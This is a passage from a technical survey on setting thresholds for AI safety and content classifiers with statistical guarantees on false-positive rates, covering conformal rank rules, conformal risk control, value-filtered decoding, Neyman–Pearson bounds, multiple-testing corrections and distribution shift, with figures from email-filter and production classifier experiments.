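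On this reading, the improvement comes mostly from counting tied scores correctly, which a careful operator could have done on the validation set. The extra 1 in the p-value contributes little, because it moves the threshold by only one calibration message. Bista and colleagues note that a raw threshold chosen with knowledge of the test labels could match the rank rule exactly, because both use the same ordering of emails. The rank rule's advantage is that it finds an acceptable threshold before deployment and comes with a proof.

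The results for BERT support this. Its raw threshold already met the target, so there was nothing to correct. If 2% of emails were phishing or spam, the rank rule would reduce BERT's false positives from 83 to 58 per 10,000 emails, but only because the rule's threshold happened to be slightly stricter.

There are two ways to get better results from a coarse scorer. One is to make its scores finer. Bista and colleagues ran GPT-4o with random variation in its answers and averaged three scores for each email, which produced 105 distinct values. The rank rule then gave a detection rate of 73.2% at an FPR of 0.5%. Finer scores alone are not enough, though. A single randomised run had 33 distinct values, three times as many as the original scorer, but detected only 28.5%. Averaging presumably helped mostly by cancelling the noise that the randomness had added.

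The other way is to break ties by lot. If G calibration scores are higher than the new one and E are equal to it, the randomised p-value is

$$p=\frac{G+U(E+1)}{n+1},$$

with U drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 for each message. The system now flags a random part of a tied group, and the average FPR equals the target exactly. For GPT-4o the detection rate rose to 80.0%, with an observed FPR of 1.1%. But 17.2% of the decisions on test emails depended on the draw, and changing the random seed reversed 7.0% of them. It would be hard to explain to a customer that their email was blocked by lot.

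The detection rates may not carry over to a working inbox. Spam made up 71% of the harmful emails, and a simple text classifier correctly identified which collection an email came from 97.7% of the time, so the scorers may have partly learned to recognise the collections. The experiment also uses only one main calibration set, so low FPRs on its test emails illustrate the average guarantee but don't test it. The proof already establishes that guarantee if the emails are exchangeable.

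### Other losses

The rank argument bounds the chance of a yes-or-no event. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended it to any bounded loss that can only fall, or stay the same, as the threshold rises. Let $L_i(t)$ be the loss on message i at threshold t, and let B be the largest possible loss. The operator picks the lowest threshold for which

$$\frac{L_1(t)+\dots+L_n(t)+B}{n+1}\le\alpha.$$

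The expected loss on a new exchangeable message is then at most α. For false positives, the loss is 1 if the system flags a harmless message and 0 otherwise. With 19 flags in the calibration set, the left-hand side is (19 + 1)/2,001, so the formula reproduces the rank rule.

The proof starts from a threshold that the operator cannot compute, the lowest one at which the average loss over all n + 1 messages, including the new one, is at most α. This threshold does not depend on the order of the messages. Exchangeability makes the new message equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss at this threshold equals the average, which is at most α. The operator doesn't know the new message's loss, so they assume the largest possible value, B. This assumption can only raise the threshold, which cannot increase the loss, so the expected loss at the operator's threshold is also at most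 α.

Suppose each false positive delays a harmless user by a recorded number of minutes, up to 60, and the operator wants the average delay per harmless message to be at most half a minute. With 2,000 calibration messages, the delays of the flagged ones can total at most 0.5 × 2,001 − 60 = 940.5 minutes. The operator chooses the lowest threshold that meets this limit.

One of the paper's examples is a program that marks polyps in medical images, with a target of missing at most 10% of the polyp pixels. Over 1,000 random splits of the data into calibration and test images, the program missed 9.87% on average.

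The guarantee depends on the loss moving in only one direction as the threshold rises. The overall share of wrong decisions can rise or fall, because a higher threshold clears more harmless messages but also misses more harmful ones. For losses that can move both ways, Angelopoulos and colleagues construct cases in which the rule's expected loss comes arbitrarily close to the maximum.

### Value-filtered decoding

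A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) introduces a safety filter that checks every token. A small classifier uses the model's internal state to estimate the probability that the finished answer will be safe. The paper calls this estimate the *value*. If a proposed token would bring the value below a threshold c, the filter rejects the token and draws another. An intervention is unnecessary when the filter changes an answer that would have been safe anyway.

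If the classifier knew the true probabilities, there would be a bound with no need for calibration data. Suppose that every prompt has a 90% chance of a safe answer. The probability that the true value ever falls below c during a safe answer is then at most

$$\frac{c}{1-c}\times\frac{0.1}{0.9},$$

which is 1.2% for c = 0.1. The proof uses the fact that, among safe answers, the odds of an unsafe outcome behave like a gambler's fortune in a fair game, which is unlikely ever to grow very large. An estimated value need not behave this way, so the bound fails for any classifier that people can actually build.

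Einbinder and colleagues therefore used conformal risk control. They generated answers without the filter, kept the safe ones, and recorded the lowest value that each answer reached at any token. The filter would have changed an answer exactly when this minimum was below c. Since each answer has a single minimum, the operator can set c by rank, this time counting from the bottom because a low value is suspicious. With 860 safe answers and a target of 5%, the operator can raise c only as long as the filter would have changed no more than 42 of them.

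The bound holds however poor the classifier is, provided that the calibration answers and new safe answers are exchangeable. A poor classifier only lowers c, so the filter catches less. In the experiments, the rate of unnecessary interventions closely followed the targets, which ranged from 5% to 85%. These targets would be far too high for a system that blocks messages, but here an intervention rewrites part of an answer, so the user may still get a useful one. On one dataset, with a target of 45%, the share of harmless answers rose from 84% to 93.5%.

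The guarantee covers a whole answer rather than each check. If each check had a 1% false-positive rate and the checks were independent, the filter would interfere with 87% of safe 200-token answers. Real checks on neighbouring tokens are strongly correlated, so the true figure would be lower, but the per-check rate alone doesn't determine it. Taking the minimum over each calibration answer avoids this problem because the minimum already reflects the correlation.

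The same applies to a content classifier that checks a conversation after every message. To bound the share of harmless conversations it ever interrupts, the operator has to calibrate on the highest score in each conversation. If the 2,000 calibration messages came from 200 conversations, the calibration set would have only 200 scores, and the threshold for a 1% target would be the second-highest.

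## A guarantee for the threshold actually deployed

The rank rule keeps the false-positive rate at or below 1% on average over all the calibration sets an operator might have drawn. But the operator draws only one set and uses the resulting threshold, perhaps for months. If that set contains unusually few high-scoring messages, the threshold is too low, and harmless users face a higher false-positive rate until somebody recalibrates. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2022) describes a company in this position, which has acquired one expensive set of clean examples and can learn very little from the average guarantee about how its own system will perform.

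### How far one threshold can stray

If scores are continuous, so that ties never occur, the true FPR has a known distribution over calibration sets. For each calibration message, some share of all harmless traffic would score higher. A randomly drawn harmless message is as likely to score in the top 1% of harmless traffic as in any other 1%, so this share is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The calibration message with the 20th-highest score has the 20th-smallest share. If the operator uses that score as the threshold, that share is the false-positive rate.

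The true FPR therefore behaves like the 20th-smallest of 2,000 independent random numbers between 0 and 1. For the u-th smallest of n such numbers to land at x, u − 1 of them must fall below x and n − u above it. Counting the ways this can happen gives the density

$$f(x)=\frac{n!}{(u-1)!\,(n-u)!}\;x^{u-1}(1-x)^{n-u},$$

which is the Beta distribution with parameters u and n + 1 − u. Bates and colleagues credit the result to earlier work. Neither the quality of the classifier nor the nature of the traffic appears in it.

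In the running example, the FPR follows Beta(20, 1981), with a mean of 1.0% and a standard deviation of 0.22 percentage points. It lies between 0.66% and 1.39% in nine draws out of ten. It exceeds 1% in about 47% of draws and 1.5% in about 2%. The average guarantee still holds because the draws below 1% offset the draws above it.

A larger calibration set narrows the spread, but slowly. The standard deviation, as a fraction of the target, is roughly one divided by the square root of nα, which is 22% here. Reducing it to 10% takes 10,000 messages for a target of 1%, and 100,000 for a target of 0.1%. The chance of exceeding the target, however, rises slowly towards one half as n grows, because the rule is designed to put the average at the target and the distribution becomes more symmetrical.

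When scores can tie, the FPR no longer follows a Beta distribution. But if the system flags only messages that score strictly above the threshold, ties can only make a high FPR less likely than the Beta distribution implies.

### The Neyman–Pearson umbrella algorithm

An operator who wants the deployed threshold itself to meet the target has to set it higher. Tong, Feng and Li (2016) worked out how much higher in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*. Neyman–Pearson classification means catching as many harmful items as possible while keeping the false-positive rate under a fixed limit. Their "umbrella" algorithm works with any classifier that produces scores. The developer trains the classifier on the harmful examples and half of the harmless ones, scores the other half, and picks one of those scores as the threshold.

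The argument for which score to pick goes as follows, for a target of 1% and continuous scores.

1. Let q be the score that exactly 1% of harmless traffic exceeds. Nobody knows q, but it is a fixed number.
2. A threshold has an FPR above 1% exactly when it lies below q.
3. Suppose m calibration scores lie above the threshold, which is itself the next-highest score. The threshold can be below q only if at most m calibration scores exceed q.
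4. Each calibration message exceeds q with probability 1%, independently of the others, so the number that do so is binomial.

The probability that the deployed threshold breaks the limit is therefore

$$P(\mathrm{FPR}>\alpha)\;\le\;\sum_{i=0}^{m}\binom{n}{i}\alpha^{i}(1-\alpha)^{n-i},$$

with equality for continuous scores. With 2,000 messages and m = 19, the sum is 47%, matching the Beta distribution. It falls to 6.5% for m = 13 and 3.8% for m = 12. An operator who accepts a failure probability δ of 5% can thus leave only 12 calibration messages above the threshold instead of 19, and should use the 13th-highest score.

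A fixed threshold could also pass the exact binomial test on 2,000 messages with at most 12 flags. Choosing a threshold on the test data normally invalidates the test, but the umbrella rule avoids this problem because its failure depends on a single fixed score, q. Whichever threshold it chooses, the rule breaks the limit only if too few calibration messages exceed q, so the guarantee has to account for only that one event. The rule permits a higher flag rate (12 in 2,000) than splitting the set in two, where the second half of 1,000 messages could produce at most 4 flags.

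To show what happens without the correction, Tong and colleagues simulated 1,000 data sets, each with about 500 harmless and 500 harmful examples, whose scores followed two overlapping bell curves. For each set they chose the lowest threshold that flagged at most 5% of the harmless examples. They then computed each threshold's true FPR from the known curves, and only about half of the thresholds had a true FPR below 5%. Five-fold cross-validation did no better, because there was nothing to train and averaging the flag rates of five equal parts of a data set gives the rate for the whole set. With the umbrella rule at δ = 5%, at least 95% of the thresholds had a true FPR within the limit.

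A further simulation measured error rates on separate test data and picked the threshold from the resulting curve. All the chosen thresholds had an FPR of at most 5% on the test data, but about 30% of them had a true FPR above 5%.

The stricter threshold gives up some of the permitted false positives, and hence some detection. Its FPR averages 13/2,001, or 0.65%, where the rank rule's averages 1.0%. The table shows both rules for a target of 1%, with δ = 5% for the umbrella rule:

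| Calibration messages | Rank rule: messages above threshold | Rank rule: chance that FPR exceeds 1% | Umbrella rule: messages above threshold | Umbrella rule: average FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 2 | 42% | 0 | 0.33% |
| 500 | 4 | 44% | 1 | 0.40% |
| 1,000 | 9 | 46% | 4 | 0.50% |
| 2,000 | 19 | 47% | 12 | 0.65% |
| 10,000 | 99 | 49% | 83 | 0.84% |

How much this reduces detection depends on the classifier, and the reduction can be large for a coarse scorer. One threshold on Claude Sonnet 4's email scores flagged 0.8% of legitimate emails and caught 87.5% of the phishing and spam. If 2,000 calibration emails had scored like the legitimate test emails, about 16 would have been above that threshold, few enough for the rank rule but too many for the umbrella rule. The next stricter threshold in the earlier table caught 72.9%.

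The umbrella rule also needs a stronger assumption than the rank argument, which required only exchangeability. Step 4 requires the messages to be independent, as Tong and colleagues and Bates and colleagues both acknowledge. If the 2,000 messages came from 50 users, one unusual user could have sent all 12 messages above the threshold.

Tong and colleagues also suggest repeating the random split several times and combining the resulting classifiers by vote. In their experiments, this controlled the false-positive rate and reduced misses, but their proof covers only a single split.

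### The smallest set that can support the promise

The highest threshold the umbrella rule can choose is the top calibration score, which leaves no calibration messages above it. The sum then has one term, (1 − α)ⁿ, and this has to be at most δ:

$$n\;\ge\;\frac{\log\delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}.$$

With δ = 5%, the minimum is 59 messages for a target of 5% and, as for a fixed threshold that flags nothing, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. That is about three times as many as the rank rule needs. (Tong and colleagues give two more examples but print them the wrong way round. The minimum is 29 for a target of 10% with δ = 5%, and 45 for a target of 5% with δ = 10%.)

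Raising the confidence level requires far fewer additional messages than lowering the target. Going from 95% to 99% confidence (reducing δ from 5% to 1%) raises the minimum sample for a 1% target from 299 messages to 459, while reducing the target tenfold multiplies the minimum by about ten. With 2,000 messages, the same increase in confidence lowers the number permitted above the threshold from 12 to 9.

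Operators usually have plenty of harmless messages, so the minimum matters mainly when the target false-positive rate is very low. It matters more if they swap the two classes and use the same rule to bound the miss rate, because confirmed harmful examples are often scarce. Tong, Xia and colleagues (2020), in *Neyman-Pearson classification*, give a medical example with 181 lung-cancer patients, of whom 31 have mesothelioma. To limit the classifier's error rate on mesothelioma cases to 5%, with 95% confidence, the rule needs 59 such cases just to set the threshold. With all 31 cases, the lowest rate it could certify is 9.2%. Their alternative has no minimum, but it is not distribution-free, because it assumes that the patients' measurements are normally distributed.

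### A promise about the next 2,000 messages

*Conformal Tradeoffs* (Zwart, 2026) derives the stricter threshold from the Beta distribution. Its *small-sample Beta correction* takes the largest u for which a Beta(u, n + 1 − u) variable is at or below the target with probability at least 1 − δ. In the running example, u is 13, so the threshold is again the 13th-highest score. The two rules always agree here because the Beta probability equals the binomial sum.

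The correction adds a version for a limited period. The true FPR is a long-run rate, but an operator may care more about a particular batch of traffic. Even if the true FPR is 0.9%, more than 1% of the next 2,000 harmless messages could be flagged. The number of flags in the batch follows a beta-binomial distribution, which accounts for the randomness of both the calibration set and the batch.

For a batch of 2,000 harmless messages, the operator can set the threshold so that only 10 calibration messages score above it, instead of 12. The chance that more than 20 of the new messages score above it is then about 3.5%, compared with about 5.4% if 11 calibration messages do. This calculation depends only on how the 4,000 old and new scores interleave when sorted together, so exchangeability is enough, without the independence that the umbrella rule assumes.

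Zwart tested the correction on sets of predicted labels, where an error is a set that leaves out the true label. The arithmetic is the same as for false positives. With 100 calibration cases, a limit of 10%, δ = 10% and batches of 100, the error rate exceeded the limit in 41% of simulated batches under the usual rank rule and in 9.6% under the correction.

He also applied the long-established alternative, a correction based on the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which broke the limit in 0.04% of the simulated batches. Such caution is costly. On Tox21, a collection of twelve chemical toxicity tests, the three methods missed the target in the following shares of random data splits, and gave a single definite label to the following shares of compounds:

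| Method | Splits that missed the target | Compounds with one definite label |
|---|---|---|
| Usual rank rule | 30.5% | 52% |
| Small-sample Beta correction | 6.8% | 40% |
| Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz | 0.5% | 22% |

The accepted failure probability was 10%, so the last method gave up a good deal of usefulness for protection that nobody had asked for.

### Choosing the target after seeing the scores

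Everything so far requires the operator to fix the target false-positive rate before looking at the calibration scores. Operators are often tempted to choose the target afterward: they plot the detection rate at each possible threshold, see that a 1% target misses too much, and settle on 1.4%.

Each threshold has its own 95% upper bound on the FPR, calculated from the binomial sum. Each bound fails in at most 5% of calibration sets, but bounds for different thresholds fail in different sets, so the chance that at least one is false is higher than 5%. An operator who compares all the bounds and picks the most attractive may well pick a false one. Tong and colleagues plot these bounds as "NP-ROC bands" and recommend using the plot to choose the target in light of the data. Their proof covers each point separately, so it doesn't support that use.

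To choose freely, the operator needs a bound that is *uniform*, meaning that with probability 1 − δ it holds for every threshold at once. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality provides one. For any δ up to one half,

$$P\!\left(\mathrm{FPR}(t)\le\widehat{\mathrm{FPR}}(t)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}\ \text{ for every threshold } t\right)\ge 1-\delta,$$

where the hat marks the share of calibration messages above t. With 2,000 messages and δ = 5%, the added term is 2.7 percentage points. (The two-sided form that Bates and colleagues use has ln(2/δ) in place of ln(1/δ) and adds 3.0 points.) Hoeffding's inequality added the same 2.7 points for a single fixed threshold, so the extension to all thresholds is in a sense free. But it shares Hoeffding's weakness at low rates, and certifying any threshold at 1% again takes about 15,000 messages.

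Bates and colleagues built a uniform bound that is tight at low rates and loose elsewhere, and expressed it as *calibration-conditional p-values*. The ordinary conformal p-value of a message is j/(n + 1), where j is one plus the number of calibration scores at least as high. They replace this with a larger number b_j, choosing b₁ ≤ b₂ ≤ … ≤ bₙ so that

$$P\big(U_{(1)}\le b_1,\dots,U_{(n)}\le b_n\big)\ge 1-\delta,$$

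where U₍ⱼ₎ is the j-th smallest of n independent uniform random numbers. As the derivation of the Beta distribution showed, U₍ⱼ₎ behaves like the true FPR at the j-th highest calibration score. With probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration set, flagging messages whose adjusted p-value is at most α then gives an FPR of at most α, for every α at once.

There are many valid sequences of b's. Bates and colleagues recommend one derived from a generalisation of Simes' inequality, a result from the theory of multiple tests. For even n it begins with

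$$b_1=1-\delta^{2/n}\approx\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

With 2,000 messages and δ = 5%, the lowest possible p-value rises from 0.05% to 0.30%. At a target of 1%, the operator can leave 10 calibration messages above the threshold. So the freedom to choose the target afterwards costs two messages out of the 12 that the umbrella rule allowed. The upper bounds for the umbrella rule's own threshold, which has 12 calibration messages above it, show the same thing:

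| 95% upper bound on the FPR | Value |
|---|---|
| For this threshold only | 0.97% |
| Uniform, Simes | 1.13% |
| Uniform, Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz | 3.3% |

Bates and colleagues give two other adjustments. The first is approximate and is meant for very large calibration sets. The second uses computer simulation to combine the first with the Simes sequence, and it is valid at any sample size. With 1,000 calibration messages, the second adjustment is almost identical to Simes at low p-values.

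The adjusted p-values are useful when an operator combines evidence from many messages. Ordinary conformal p-values all depend on the same calibration set, so if one is too low, the others probably are too. Fisher's method, a standard way to pool p-values into one test, assumes that they are independent. Bates and colleagues show that with 2,000 calibration messages and a pool of 6,000, three times as many, a test with a nominal 5% error rate raises a false alarm 20.5% of the time. For the worst tenth of calibration sets, the rate is at least 72%. Pooling only the 20 messages of one conversation would raise the false-alarm rate very little.

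Some procedures remain valid despite the dependence. For example, an operator can apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to a batch of messages, which uses the batch's own p-values to choose how many to flag. With ordinary conformal p-values, this still limits the expected share of flags that are wrong, but again only on average over calibration sets.

### Choosing among classifiers

A uniform bound covers every threshold of one classifier, but developers usually compare several classifiers. Suppose an operator has ten candidates, sets a threshold for each by the umbrella rule on the same 2,000 messages, and deploys the one that catches the most harmful examples. Choosing a classifier by its results voids the guarantee, as it did for fixed thresholds. The comparison also favours candidates whose thresholds are too low, because a lower threshold catches more harmful messages.

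The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the failure probability by the number of candidates. With ten candidates, each gets δ = 0.5%, and at most 9 calibration messages can lie above each threshold instead of 12. With a hundred candidates, at most 6 can. The chance that any threshold exceeds the false-positive limit is then at most 5%, however the candidates depend on each other, so the operator can deploy whichever detects the most.

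*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) generalised this approach. The operator lists every candidate setting, which could be a threshold, a classifier with a threshold, or several thresholds used together. For each one, the operator tests the hypothesis that its error rate exceeds the target. For false positives, the p-value is the probability that a setting with an FPR of exactly 1% would flag no more calibration messages than this one did. Rejecting the hypothesis certifies the setting. A correction for multiple tests keeps the chance of certifying even one bad setting below δ, so the operator can choose among the certified settings by any criterion, including performance on the same data. If no setting passes, the method returns nothing.

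Bonferroni becomes stricter than necessary when the list is long. With a grid of 1,000 thresholds for one classifier, each test gets δ = 0.005%, and at most 4 of the 2,000 calibration messages can lie above a certified threshold. Angelopoulos and colleagues do better by testing in a fixed order. The operator tests each threshold at the full 5%, working down from the highest, and stops at the first failure. The procedure can certify a bad threshold only if it certifies the first bad one it tests, and that single test has at most a 5% chance of error. On a fine enough grid, the procedure stops once 13 calibration messages lie above the threshold, so the lowest certified threshold has 12 above it, the same number as under the umbrella rule.

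(Those figures use the exact binomial p-value, which is valid because a false positive either happens or doesn't. Angelopoulos and colleagues use a more general p-value that also works for graded losses. It would permit 10 messages instead of 12.)

The order must not depend on the calibration data, but it can use any other information. For a single threshold, the natural order is from high to low. A system with several thresholds may have no natural order. *Constitutional Classifiers*, for example, describes a search over combinations of thresholds for an input classifier and an output classifier. An operator of such a system can use a separate portion of the data to find a promising path through the combinations, then test along that path. Another option is a network of tests, in which each certified combination passes its share of the failure probability to its neighbours.

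Angelopoulos and colleagues tested a network of this kind on a system with two thresholds. The system either rejected an image as foreign to its training data or returned a set of possible labels. They limited false alarms to 5% and wrong label sets to 1%, with δ = 10%, and used 8,000 calibration images to choose among about a million pairs of thresholds. The chosen pair exceeded a limit in 10% of repetitions, so the method used all of the permitted failure probability. The system also recognised over 99% of the foreign images, but these came from a very different collection and were presumably easy to spot.

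In the same paper, a carefully optimised uniform bound consistently did worse than even Bonferroni. By contrast, the uniform bound for Simes p-values gave up only two messages out of 12, because the Simes sequence uses the known distribution of ranks. That distribution exists only because a false positive depends on whether one score exceeds another, and a generic bound for arbitrary losses has no comparable structure to use.

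Corrections of this kind do not cover candidates that the operator creates after looking at the calibration results. If a developer notices which harmless messages score too high and retrains the classifier to lower their scores, the retrained classifier is a new candidate that was not on the list, and it needs a fresh calibration set.

Risk also accumulates across fresh calibration sets. An operator who recalibrates every month on 2,000 new messages, using the umbrella rule with δ = 5%, has about a 37% chance of deploying at least one threshold with an FPR above 1% over a year.

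### The guarantees compared

The figures below are for a target rate of 1% and, except in the rank rule, a failure probability of 5%.

| Method | What is random | What the operator can promise | Fewest harmless messages | Messages above threshold, out of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact bound, threshold fixed beforehand | Test set | This threshold's FPR is at most 1% | 299 | 12 |
| Rank rule | Calibration set and new message | The FPR is at most 1% on average over calibration sets | 99 | 19 |
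| Umbrella rule, or tests in a fixed order | Calibration set | The deployed threshold's FPR is at most 1% | 299 | 12 |
| Small-sample Beta correction for a batch | Calibration set and batch | At most 1% of the next 2,000 harmless messages are flagged | 306 | 10 |
| Calibration-conditional p-values (Simes) | Calibration set | The FPR is within the target, whichever target the operator picks afterwards | about 600 | 10 |
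| Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz | Calibration set | The same | about 15,000 | none possible |
| Bonferroni, best of ten classifiers | Calibration set | The chosen classifier's FPR is at most 1% | 528 | 9 |

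## Exchangeability and how deployment breaks it

Every guarantee so far assumes that new harmless messages are exchangeable with the calibration messages, or that both are independent draws from the same distribution. No calculation on the calibration scores can establish this, because it depends on where the messages came from. An operator has to check it against how the classifier is actually deployed.

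### Five deployments

Suppose the operator in the running example has an archive of one month's harmless messages, draws 2,000 of them at random for calibration, and applies the threshold to the rest. The random draw makes the calibration messages exchangeable with the rest, so the average guarantee holds even if the traffic drifted during the month or half the messages came from one user. But the guarantee covers only the rest of that archive. If the operator calibrates on the first three weeks and tests on the fourth, there is no random draw and the argument fails.

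Messages from one month are exchangeable with the next month's traffic only if the date carries no information about the scores. A new school term might bring chemistry homework, or a product launch might bring a new group of customers. Collecting more messages from the first month does not help, because if traffic changes every month, those messages are exchangeable with each other but not with the next month's. However, the prevalence of harmful messages, which commonly changes, can double without affecting the FPR as long as the harmless ones stay the same, because the calibration set contains only harmless messages.

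Exchangeability fails from the start when a public dataset is used in place of production traffic, because different people wrote the messages for different reasons. The people whose conversations are in WildChat, for example, are not a random sample of any company's customers, so any agreement between the false-positive rate on WildChat and the rate in production is an empirical finding that the bound does not guarantee.

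Changing the classifier also breaks exchangeability, because the calibration scores and the new scores no longer come from the same function. The operator can fix this by rescoring the calibration messages with the new version, provided the developers did not train it on them. Rescoring is not enough if the classifier also reads a language model's answers and that model has changed, because the old answers came from the old model. In the final system Cunningham and colleagues describe, the first-stage classifier uses the internal activations of the model it guards, so replacing the model changes the classifier too.

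Updates can raise or lower the false-positive rate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced that the model would return on 1 July with a new cybersecurity classifier that would flag benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The company did not say how much more often. In August it retrained the model's biology classifier. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), this cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's own tests. A bound calculated before either update would not apply after it.

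Users who react to the filter are the hardest case. The threshold depends on the calibration messages, and people change what they write after the filter blocks them. Someone whose coding question was refused may rephrase it, split it into parts or move to another product. Later messages therefore depend on which calibration set the operator drew, so they are not independent of it and generally not exchangeable with it. The FPR may well fall as harmless users learn which wording to avoid, but no theorem guarantees this.

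### How much a shift can add

The damage from a shift has a simple upper limit. Let P be the distribution of harmless messages at calibration and Q their distribution in deployment. The *total variation distance* between them is the largest difference in probability that they give to any event:

$$d_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,Q)=\sup_{A}\,|Q(A)-P(A)|.$$

It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common.

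"The message scores above t" is one such event. Its probability under P is the old FPR at threshold t, and its probability under Q is the new one, so

$$\mathrm{FPR}_Q(t)\le \mathrm{FPR}_P(t)+d_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,Q)\quad\text{for every } t.$$

This holds for every threshold, so it holds for the one the operator chose from the calibration scores, provided that Q does not depend on the calibration set. If the false-positive rate was guaranteed to be at most α on average over calibration sets, that bound becomes α plus the distance. The bound in a high-confidence guarantee increases by the same amount and still holds with probability 1 − δ. Bista and colleagues state the average version.

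The bound is nearly attained in a simple case. Suppose 2% of next month's harmless messages are of a kind that did not exist before, the classifier always flags them, and the other 98% are distributed as before. The total variation distance is 2%, so the bound for a target of 1% is 3%. The actual rate is

$$0.98\times 1\%+0.02\times 100\%=2.98\%.$$

If the new messages replaced only messages that the system used to pass, the rate would be exactly 3%.

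The penalty is added to the target, so it matters far more when the target is small. The same 2% of unfamiliar messages has these effects:

| Target rate | Rate after the shift | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.8% | 1.2 times |
| 1% | 2.98% | 3 times |
| 0.1% | 2.10% | 21 times |
| 0.05% | 2.05% | 41 times |

A false-positive rate of 0.05% doubles if five in every 10,000 harmless messages are of a new kind that the classifier always flags. An operator who knew that the distance was at most 0.5% could calibrate at 0.5% and still guarantee a rate of at most 1%. To guarantee 0.05%, the operator would need a distance below 0.05%, and hardly anybody could justify that assumption about next month's users.

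However, the bound describes the worst case, and most shifts are milder. Only changes in the scores matter, and the distance between two distributions of scores is never larger than the distance between the distributions of messages that produced them. If users switch from asking about French cooking to asking about Italian cooking, the scores may not change at all, even though the messages change a great deal.

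(Published versions of the bound can be looser. Angelopoulos and colleagues, in *Conformal Risk Control*, print one that adds the distance once for every calibration message. With 2,000 messages and a distance of 2%, that comes to 40, which is no use as a bound on a probability.)

### Measured shifts

Cunningham and colleagues provide the best public figures on how a threshold set on public data performs in production. They set the thresholds of two designs so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations. On production traffic, the older design, which has separate input and output classifiers, refused 0.073% of queries, and a single classifier that reads the whole exchange refused 0.038%. These refusal rates are also approximate upper limits on the FPR.

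Both rates came out below the setting, so in this case the public data were a conservative substitute. However, one design's rate was almost three quarters of its WildChat rate and the other's was less than two fifths, although both had the same setting. Multiplying every new classifier's rate by one constant would therefore not correct for the shift. A total variation distance of only 0.062% is enough to produce the second design's gap of 0.062 percentage points.

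Two other production figures are weaker evidence about the shift. A two-stage system refused 0.036% of queries, but the researchers had set its second stage to a 0.1% rate on WildChat with that stage running alone. Requiring the first stage to flag an exchange as well can only lower the rate. The final system flagged 0.05% of queries between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026, but the paper's main text gives no WildChat rate for comparison.

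That last measurement avoids the problem of public data because it comes from the traffic the system was meant to screen. But it was made in a *shadow deployment*, in which the system ran in the background and its refusals never reached users. The figure therefore describes December's users before they could react to being refused.

In the email experiment by Bista and colleagues, a shift in the data raised the FPR. They calibrated BERT to a target FPR of 1% on legitimate emails from Enron, an energy company, then tested it on 801 legitimate emails from SpamAssassin, a public collection for testing spam filters. It flagged 17 of them, an FPR of 2.1%. A threshold with a true FPR of 1% would flag 17 or more of 801 only about 0.4% of the time. When the calibration and test emails both came from SpamAssassin, it flagged 9, an FPR of 1.1%, and chance could easily explain the difference from the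 target.

The other scorers behaved differently on the same emails. Claude's rates stayed below 1% whichever dataset was used for calibration. GPT-4o flagged no SpamAssassin emails when calibrated on Enron, but 1.7% of Enron emails when calibrated on SpamAssassin. Its scores were so coarse that changing the calibration source moved the threshold past a whole block of emails with the same score. Barber, Candès and colleagues point out in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (2022) that nobody can tell in advance whether a shift will raise or lower the error rate without further assumptions.

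One way to test for a shift is to train a second classifier to tell calibration messages from new ones. If it does better than chance on messages it has not seen, the two groups differ. In the experiment by Bista and colleagues, a text classifier almost always recognised an email's source, a clear sign that emails from different sources are not exchangeable. Yet the false-positive rates changed by less than two percentage points, so the test does not measure how much a shift affects the false-positive rate.

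The test can also miss a shift that matters. With equal numbers of old and new messages, the best possible accuracy is one half plus half the total variation distance. A distance of 2% can triple an FPR of 1%, yet it limits accuracy to 51%. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate needs about 15,000 messages to detect the difference between 51% and 50% four times in five. It takes far fewer to detect that the share of harmless messages above the threshold has risen from 1% to 3%.

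### Weighting by density ratios

If the operator knows how the mix of messages has changed, the rank rule can take this into account. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give each calibration message a weight w(x), the ratio of its probability density in the new traffic to its density in the old. A message of a kind that has become twice as common counts twice. For a new message x with score s, the weighted p-value is

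$$p(x)=\frac{w(x)+\sum_{i:\,S_i\ge s}w(X_i)}{w(x)+\sum_{i=1}^{n}w(X_i)}.$$

The weighted p-value equals the ordinary conformal p-value when all the weights are equal. Flagging messages whose p-value is at most α restores the average guarantee if the weights are correct.

Suppose that 200 of the operator's 2,000 calibration messages are about coding, and that 12 of the 19 messages above the threshold are among them. The classifier then flags 6% of harmless coding messages and 0.4% of the others. If the share of coding messages rises from 10% to 20% next month, the FPR rises to about 1.5%. Each coding message now gets a weight of 2 and each other message a weight of 0.89, so the 19 messages above the threshold count as 30. The operator has to raise the threshold until, for instance, only seven coding messages and four others remain above it. (The total variation distance is 10% here, so the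 general bound would have allowed an FPR of 11%.)

Unequal weights leave less information in the sample. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is

$$\hat n=\frac{\big(\sum_i w(X_i)\big)^2}{\sum_i w(X_i)^2},$$

which gives 1,800 in the coding example. It can be far lower when a few messages carry most of the weight.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method by predicting the noise of aircraft wings, with a target error rate of 10%. They created a shift by resampling the test data, so they knew the weights exactly. Over 5,000 random splits, the ordinary rule had an average error rate of 9.8% without the shift and 17.8% with it. Weighting reduced the average under the shift to 9.2%, but the rate varied more between splits because the effective sample was smaller.

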